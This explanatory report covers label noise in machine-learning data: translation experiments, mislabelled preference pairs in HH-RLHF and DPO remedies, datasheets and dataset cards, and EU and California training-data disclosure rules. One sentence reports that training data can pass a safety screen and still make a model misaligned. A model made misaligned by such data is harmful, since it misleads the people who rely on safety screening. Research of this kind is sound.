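All of this assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. If an estimate has a systematic error $b$ and a random error with variance $v/n$, its expected squared error is

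$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

With a systematic error of 10 points and a standard error of 5 points at 100 examples, the typical total error is about 11.2 points. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the typical total error is still about 10 points.

The overall noise rate can hide such errors. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons in a dataset are between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, and annotators choose the wrong one 80% of the time. If they make no other mistakes, the overall noise rate is only 8%, but a model that can recognise these cases will learn to prefer the confident wrong answer. Some image models similarly learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

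Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) compared types of noise in German-to-English translation. They added noisy sentence pairs to a clean dataset and measured the result in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Without added noise, their neural system scored 27.2 and an older statistical system scored 24.0. The table shows scores after adding noise equal to 5% or 100% of the clean data:

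| Noise added | Neural, 5% | Neural, 100% | Statistical, 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misaligned pairs | 26.5 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| German words in the wrong order | 26.9 | 25.5 | 23.7 |
| German sentences copied as their own translation | 17.6 | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Unfiltered web data | 27.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

Doubling the dataset with misaligned pairs lowered the neural system's score by 1.9 points. Adding a twentieth as many untranslated sentences instead lowered it by 9.6 points. The system learned to copy its input because every untranslated pair follows that rule, whereas misaligned pairs have little in common for a model to learn.

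In a sample of 200 pairs from the web data, Khayrallah and Koehn judged only 23% acceptable and 41% misaligned, and the rest had other faults. The same data improved the statistical system, so a dataset that harms one kind of model can help another.

Newer work also suggests that removing bad pairs can help a model more than keeping the dataset large. Ranathunga and colleagues found that, for some web-mined datasets, translation models trained on only the 25,000 best-ranked pairs could match models trained on human-curated data. Correcting systematic errors can also help without adding data, as it did for handwritten pages in the RVL-CDIP audit.

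### How models learn from human preferences

Much of the current research on label noise concerns preference data, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers that people like. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the dataset records them as "chosen" and "rejected". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer A is

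$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It raises the chatbot's probability of producing the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows how noise affects this training. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels for a pair favour A, the best lead for A is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. When 90% of labels favour A, that is ln 9, or 2.2. If a quarter of them are then flipped at random, only 70% favour A and the lead falls to 0.85, so the model still prefers A, but less strongly.

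### Are over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF wrong?

In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of roughly 170,000 comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness. Im and Li report concerns that it "contains more than 25% of noise", but the two sources they cite measured different things.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their scores. The rejected answer had the higher average score in about 25% of the training pairs, and they concluded that these pairs may have incorrect labels. But reward models can also disagree with correct labels on hard or rare examples. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the rejected answer, 54% where they saw almost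 no difference, and 96% where they most strongly favoured the chosen one. Many of the worst-scoring pairs are therefore probably mislabelled, though GPT-4 and the reward models may make some of the same mistakes.

In the other source, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 pairs, with the option of marking both responses as good or both as bad. By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of the pairs (about 18% to 32%, allowing only for sampling error). In another 25%, both responses were bad.

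Both sources therefore found about 25% noise, not more. The figure from the relabelling would double to 50% if pairs with two bad answers also counted as noise.

Wang and colleagues also cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If two people each make mistakes at a rate $e$, independently of each other, they agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

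which is 63% when $e$ is about 24.5%. This seems to confirm the 25% estimate, but people who never make mistakes and simply like different answers could also agree 63% of the time.

### Separating mistakes from disagreement

Yeh and colleagues examined why their three annotators disagreed on some pairs. They attributed 37% of these pairs to different thresholds, such as how helpful an answer must be to count as good, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions. For example, a request for things to do in San Diego drew one answer about Legoland and another about shopping. Only 2% involved a clear mistake in the original label. This figure can't be applied to the whole dataset, because three new annotators are most likely to agree with one another when the original label is clearly wrong.

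Labels can also be arbitrary because annotators have to pick a winner. In one pair, both answers helped the user plan a burglary, so neither deserved to be "chosen". Contradictions become much rarer when annotators can call a tie. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public compared 209 pairs of answers from a Chinese language model. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

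The minority's labels can be worth keeping, as with the comment that only some people found sarcastic. If 70% of people prefer answer A in each pair and one randomly chosen person labels each pair, an auditor who treats the majority view as correct would call about 30% of the labels wrong. Flipping those labels would teach the model that everyone agrees. Keeping them reflects the real split in preferences only if the annotators are typical of the people the model will serve. If they aren't, collecting more labels from the same group won't help.

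Reward model scores also conflict with many labels in newer datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference datasets with one reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth showed fewer conflicts. It contains only programming tasks, where missing features and syntax errors make the better answer easier to identify. Some of the labels in the other four came from language models, so doubtful preferences don't come only from human annotators.

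### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They trained a smaller model on summaries and dialogue with 5% to 50% of the preferences reversed, and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. This fits the formula above, in which the data needed rises slowly at first as noise increases, then very steeply.

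In one comparison, three kinds of noise did similar harm when the noise rate was the same. All three were random and differed mainly in whether close comparisons were more likely to be mislabelled. None consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the result doesn't show how much harm systematic errors do. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, did not reduce the damage. Keeping only the pairs with the most confident preferences helped with some kinds of noise.

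More recent experiments mostly test remedies. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them using several modified versions of DPO. They compared each result with ordinary DPO trained on the data without added flips, so a win rate below 50% means that the model did worse than this baseline.

| Training method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
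|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| rDPO | 54% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| Dr.DPO | 53% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| RE-PO | 61% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| ROPO | 59% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

Three methods designed to tolerate noise still lost 19 to 27 points at the highest flip rate. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, which probably explains why two methods appear to improve at a 20% flip rate. Cho and colleagues did not include ordinary DPO trained on the flipped data in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much damage these methods prevented.

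PLC-DPO, the paper's own method, treats each pair as partly correct, partly flipped and partly tied. It starts with ordinary DPO, then checks how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer compared with its average preference on other pairs. A strong preference for the rejected answer shifts weight towards learning the reverse of the label, and a weak preference either way shifts it towards treating the pair as a tie. Allowing reversals accounted for most of the gain. The average win rate on four tests fell from 59% to 52% without reversals, but only to 58% without ties.

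These weights do not measure the noise rate. In a test with a larger model, the average weight on "flipped" was 27% when 5% of labels had been swapped and 47% when 30% had. Some of the original labels may already have been wrong, but Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to audit the data.

Qu and colleagues instead learn a weight for each pair, so that doubtful pairs have less influence. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Their method beat ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy data, but the comparisons don't show how much the noise hurt either method. As noise increased, the weights became less useful for distinguishing flipped pairs from unflipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.54 for unflipped pairs and 0.39 for flipped ones. At 40%, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

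HH-RLHF's original errors may explain part of this. If a dataset already has a random noise rate $r_0$ and someone flips a further share $s$ at random, the remaining signal is

$$(1-2r_0)(1-2s).$$

With $r_0$ = 25% and $s$ = 40%, only a tenth of the signal remains, the same as if 45% of the labels in a clean dataset were flipped. Under the formula for flips, training then needs 100 times as much data, rather than 25 times. Im and Li chose a cleaner dataset for their own experiments because HH-RLHF already contains so much noise.

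### Should suspect pairs be flipped or removed?

Flipping a suspect label recovers its information if the label was wrong, but creates a new error if it was right. If a share $w$ of the suspect labels is wrong, flipping them all leaves a share $1-w$ wrong, so flipping reduces the number of errors only when $w$ is more than half.

Wang and colleagues found a group of pairs that seems to meet this condition. Reward models trained only on the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs whose labels agreed least with their ten models did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Flipping those labels improved the results. Training on the next 20% gave results close to guessing, which suggests that those pairs were near ties rather than mistakes.

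Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, got a different result. They ranked pairs by difficulty, measured by how badly models trained on other parts of the data predicted the labels. Training on the hardest pairs lowered performance in all four models and both datasets they tested. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not restore it, which suggests that mislabelling was not the main cause. However, they tried flipping with only one model, on the cleaner of the two datasets, and a substantial minority of the labels could still have been wrong. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, flipping the labels of all the hard pairs would have left 70% of them wrong.

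Their explanation is that some correctly labelled comparisons are too difficult for the model. This is supported by the finding that a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Leaving out the hardest pairs improved win rates on a standard chatbot test by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. A developer who discarded the same pairs for a much larger model might lose useful examples.

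Removal also did better in the broadest comparison, by Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, which covers 13 cleaning methods and four datasets. The most consistent method asked six public reward models to vote and treated a pair as suspect if more than half preferred the rejected answer. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained chatbot's answers:

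| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Flipping the labels can't fix these prompts. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that removing suspect pairs helped on HH-RLHF, where a reward model trained only on the more reliable pairs produced a better chatbot than one trained on all of them.

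Yeh and Li had no correct labels to compare with, so the gains from removal don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Nor could they measure how many good pairs each method discarded or how many bad ones it missed. Reward models chose which pairs to remove and also scored the results, which may favour the voting method, although it generally did better when GPT-4o was the judge too. Yeh and Li put the best amount to remove at 20% to 30%, but this varied. On UltraFeedback, one method lowered the average score at every removal rate from 10% to 40%.

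Cleaning also can't remove harmful examples that the filter doesn't recognise. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

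## What can a datasheet establish about data quality, and what can it not?

People who train a model on someone else's dataset often rely on its makers' description instead of measuring the noise themselves. A good description shows where the data came from and how people collected it, but it can show how much of the data is wrong only if somebody measured that.

The best-known format for these descriptions is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document listing its operating characteristics and test results.

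### The questions in a datasheet

A datasheet consists of written answers to questions in seven sections: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The main question about quality, in the composition section, is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" The makers describe any that exist. Other questions cover whether anyone validated the data and how, whether the raw data is still available, and whether there is an erratum (a list of known mistakes), but no question requires an error rate.

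Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs labelled with people's names. For known errors, they refer readers to the dataset's website, which lists a few wrongly matched pairs and other labelling errors. They add that a name could be wrong if the original news caption was wrong. A user can learn from this where wrong names come from, but not how many there are.

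The sample datasheet also contains an error. It gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The first figure must be right, because it equals the 1,680 people with two or more photographs plus the 4,069 with one.

The main purpose of a datasheet for dataset makers is to encourage them to think about their choices while they can still change them. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, and they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They oppose generating datasheets automatically because makers would then skip this reflection. They also state that a datasheet is not "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

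The reflection involved in filling in a datasheet could plausibly improve data quality. For example, a datasheet includes a description of the labels, and writing one might have led the makers of RVL-CDIP to publish the category definitions that later auditors had to reconstruct. But Gebru and colleagues report no experiment comparing error rates in datasets made with and without a datasheet, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

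### Similar formats

Several other formats overlap with datasheets. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, review some of them.

| Format | Main content | Information about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep | An open question, with no figure required |
| Data statement | A similar description for language data, with more on the people who produced and labelled it | Annotators' backgrounds, which can help explain systematic errors |
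| Dataset nutrition label | A short standard summary, like the label on food | Can include statistics that software calculates from the data |
| Data card | A shorter relative of the datasheet, such as the one Google released with its Open Images dataset | Whatever the makers choose to include |
| Croissant | Metadata in a fixed format that software can read | Describes the dataset but does not measure its quality |

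The nutrition label comes closest to a measurement because software generates part of it from the data. Software can easily count missing values or exact duplicates, but someone still has to judge whether a caption describes its photograph.

The Croissant format makes datasets easier to find and compare. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made it compulsory in 2025 for papers submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. However, a dataset can have a valid Croissant file even if half its labels are wrong.

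Klie and colleagues reviewed the available checklists and found that most focus on bias, annotators' backgrounds, intended use and the origin of the data. They found none designed for quality management as a whole.

### How much do makers fill in?

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The study first appeared in 2023, so it describes older pages. Its checklist, based largely on the datasheet, recorded whether each piece of information was present, not whether it was correct.

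| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---:|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| What the examples are | 92% |
| How the makers acquired the examples | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling procedures | 39% |
| When the makers collected the data | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Erratum | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues checked the pages of 75 datasets on Kaggle, OpenML and UCI, and only 13 described any errors, noise or redundancies. They did not check research papers, which may contain some of the missing information.

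The design of a repository strongly affects what dataset makers report. All 25 OpenML pages and 22 of the 25 UCI pages gave information about missing values, compared with three on Kaggle and none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields each repository provides. Adding a field for errors would therefore probably produce more answers, though many might be guesses.

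Popular datasets are much better documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 (31%) had a dataset card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. This doesn't show that a good card attracts users, since well-known makers may both write better cards and get more downloads.

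"Filled in" is a low standard, because the software only checked for the five standard headings with some text below them. Even in the documentation for the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

Research papers give more detail, but few include an error rate. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labelled, written or checked some of the data. About 18% of those 314 gave an error rate, and the median rate was 6%. Most of these rates came from samples, and the median sample had 200 examples. A 6% error rate measured on 200 examples has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

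Reporting was rarer still for datasets built by crawling or automatic labelling. Only 16 of 293 papers on such datasets reported that people had checked the results, and ten of those gave an error rate, with a median of 8.6%. These figures may make the field look better than it is, because Klie and colleagues looked only at leading venues and relied on a website that favours popular datasets. They could also count only what papers reported, so some dataset makers may have measured an error rate and left it out.

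Dataset makers have understandable reasons to leave information out of a datasheet. Egele and colleagues note that companies often treat details of their data as confidential, and that teams see documentation as optional work to do last. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that an honest datasheet takes time and can expose its makers to legal risk.

### Facts, measurements and assurances

A statement in a datasheet can be a fact that the makers know, a measurement that a reader could repeat, or an assurance. The table gives an example of each:

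| Statement | What it supports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: "We took each name from the caption of a news photograph." | Expecting certain kinds of error, such as names copied from wrong captions | Compare the labels with the original pages, collection code or logs |
| Measurement: "Two people checked 500 random labels against the published criteria, and 30 were wrong." | An estimate of the error rate for this version and these criteria | Draw another random sample and apply the same criteria |
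| Assurance: "We cleaned the data carefully." | Believing that the makers made some effort | Ask what they removed, then measure what remains |

A datasheet can record facts that may be known only to the dataset's makers, such as what they told the annotators or which crawl they used. These facts are the most valuable part of many datasheets because an outsider often can't recover them from the finished dataset. Auditors can also use facts about collection to decide where to look for problems. For example, if software chose the image-caption pairs by CLIP score, an auditor should expect captions that repeat text in the image.

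A correct measurement can mislead readers who apply it to data it doesn't cover. For example, CCAligned's published precision of over 90% on six languages was for pairs of web pages, not for the sentence pairs that did so badly in the later audit.

Klie and colleagues give another example. The makers of TACRED, the dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. With 300 random examples, chance alone gives a range of only about 4% to 10%, so the two teams must have differed in their criteria, their care or how they drew the examples. Klie and colleagues present the gap as a reason to use larger samples, but a larger sample alone would not have closed it.

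Assurances are harder to use because they are too vague to test. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild says that a few duplicate photographs may remain, and suggests that they are too few to have much effect on training or testing. That may well be true, but the datasheet doesn't report a count, which a search for near-duplicates could provide.

Vague warnings have the same weakness. Yang, Liang and Zou quote one dataset card's warning that "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected". This is more candid than claiming the data is clean, but it would be equally true of a dataset with 1% noise and one with 40%.

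*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to analyse the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. It applies 143 indicators, covering subjects such as consent, privacy and reliability. An indicator gets a "yes" if the documentation mentions the subject and a "yes with evidence or justification" if it also backs up the statement. For example, a statement that speakers took part voluntarily gets a "yes", and including the message the speakers received gets the higher answer. Hutiri and colleagues point out that someone still has to read the message and judge whether the speakers were free to refuse. A "no" means only that the information is missing, so it isn't evidence that the makers did anything wrong.

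### Can a rubric measure quality from the documentation?

Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets are too open-ended to help much in judging quality. Dataset creators can give vague answers, conference reviewers may not have time to interpret them, and there is no common scale for comparing datasets. They propose DataRubrics, which covers ten aspects of a dataset: its sources, annotators, novelty, creation, usefulness for a task, annotation guidelines, quality assurance, human languages, non-human languages (such as notations for molecules) and code. For each aspect, a person or a language model chooses from defined labels, explains the choice and cites the supporting passage in the dataset's paper.

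Datasheets can be hard to compare, since two makers can answer the question about errors in ways that have nothing in common. But Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to make creators reflect and to help users choose, and had already ruled out using them as proof. Winata and colleagues accept that datasheets were not meant for automated evaluation. They argue that reviewers now need automated evaluation because conferences receive so many more papers. A maker could reasonably use both proposals, since they serve different purposes.

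The comparison table in "Datasheets Aren't Enough" also understates what datasheets cover. It marks them as covering only two of its eleven features, the creation of the data and its usefulness. Yet Gebru and colleagues include questions about where the data came from, who collected it, whether anyone validated it and whether the processing software is available.

A bigger problem is that DataRubrics rates a dataset's documentation rather than the data itself. Its instructions require the AI judge to rely strictly on the text of the paper and not to infer anything else. This is a sensible way to prevent guessing, but it means the judge never sees an example from the dataset. Two datasets with identical descriptions should get the same ratings, even if 2% of the labels are wrong in one and 30% in the other. A dataset's maker could also improve its ratings by rewriting the paper without correcting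 any labels.

Even establishing what a paper reports is difficult. Winata and colleagues had experts apply the rubric to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a second expert reviewed each set of answers. The researchers then rechecked 100 answers with the help of GPT-4.1 mini and found that 26% were still wrong. Their tests compare the model's reading of the papers with people's, so they don't measure whether highly rated datasets contain fewer errors.

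An automated rubric could still save a lot of work. Klie and colleagues spent over 100 hours recording how the makers of text datasets had managed quality, and software could do a rough version of this for thousands of papers. If a rubric gave full marks for quality assurance only to papers that report a repeatable error rate, it would also give dataset makers a reason to measure one.

### What the law requires developers to publish

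The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so most of it concerns where the data came from.

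Providers must name and link to every large public dataset they used, where "large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images. If they crawled the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content supplied, with a shorter list for small companies. They must also report any use of private datasets, user data and synthetic data. For the total amount of text, they choose one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle range is 10,000 times its lower limit.

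The template has no field for error rates, duplicates, wrong labels or mismatched pairs, though a provider could add an error rate in the optional comment boxes. The section on data processing covers only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. It explicitly excludes methods of selecting data to make a model more capable, which would include most of the quality filters described earlier. A provider can therefore complete the template without revealing whether it used a quality classifier or how much text the classifier removed.

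A summary can still help someone investigate quality. If it names a public dataset, anyone can download a sample and check it. But that sample may differ from the data the model was trained on, because the provider may have used only part of the dataset and only has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from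 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels and the period of collection. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose. This disclosure is closer to a statement about quality than what the EU template requires, but it doesn't have to include an error rate either. A developer could write that it removed duplicates and low-quality text to improve the model, without giving any figures.

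### What developers have published

Compliance with the EU rule started slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief passages about training data in their model cards. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though Microsoft had published a similar document for its Phi-4 model.

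By the time enforcement began in August, companies had published considerably more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had all published theirs, but that some were very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* compares the summaries online, covering models including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

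Coverage is still incomplete. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic. Some of these summaries may exist where the researchers did not look. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have also released training-data summaries to comply with disclosure law, according to the online article *The AI Training Data Disclosure Act*.

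Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents they found in January on 242 points, such as whether each field was complete and clear. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In one place where the template calls for information about data sources, Microsoft instead gave an assurance that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

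These grades, like DataRubrics scores, apply to the document rather than the data it describes. Bria AI's summary scored 100% in every section on data sources, but the company reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. A model trained on noisy web pages could get an excellent grade if its provider listed the sources clearly, and one trained on carefully checked data could fail if its provider left fields blank.

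### A model entry for a measured error rate

A useful error rate needs only a few lines of explanation. This invented entry could go in a datasheet, a dataset card or the comments box of the EU template:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 2.4 million photographs with captions, version 1.2 |
| Criteria | A pair is mismatched if the caption describes nothing visible in the photograph. Vague or misspelled captions still count as matched. The full instructions are published with the dataset. |
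| Sampling method | Random selection from all 2.4 million pairs, after filtering |
| Sample size | 500 pairs |
| Rater agreement | Two people judged every pair independently and agreed on 466 (93%, Cohen's kappa 0.58). A third person decided the other 34. |
| Result | 41 mismatched pairs (8.2%) |
| 95% interval | 5.8% to 10.6%, allowing only for chance in the selection of pairs |
| Date | March 2026 |

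The sample size follows Klie and colleagues, who recommend inspecting at least 500 examples, or all of them if the dataset is smaller, and reporting an interval. Selecting the pairs after filtering matters because a rate measured on the raw crawl would include pairs removed before training. The version and date matter because makers may later correct or extend the dataset.

Reporting the raters' disagreements shows how much the result depends on judgment. Suppose both raters rejected 27 pairs. Counting only those as mismatched would give a rate of 5.4%, while adding all 34 disputed pairs would give 12.2%. That range is wider than the sampling interval, so clearer criteria might improve the estimate more than a larger sample would.

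The makers should also publish the 500 pairs and each rater's answers. Another team could then judge the same pairs to check for differences in judgment, or draw 500 new pairs to test the whole estimate. At 30 seconds per pair, judging 500 pairs would take each rater just over four hours.
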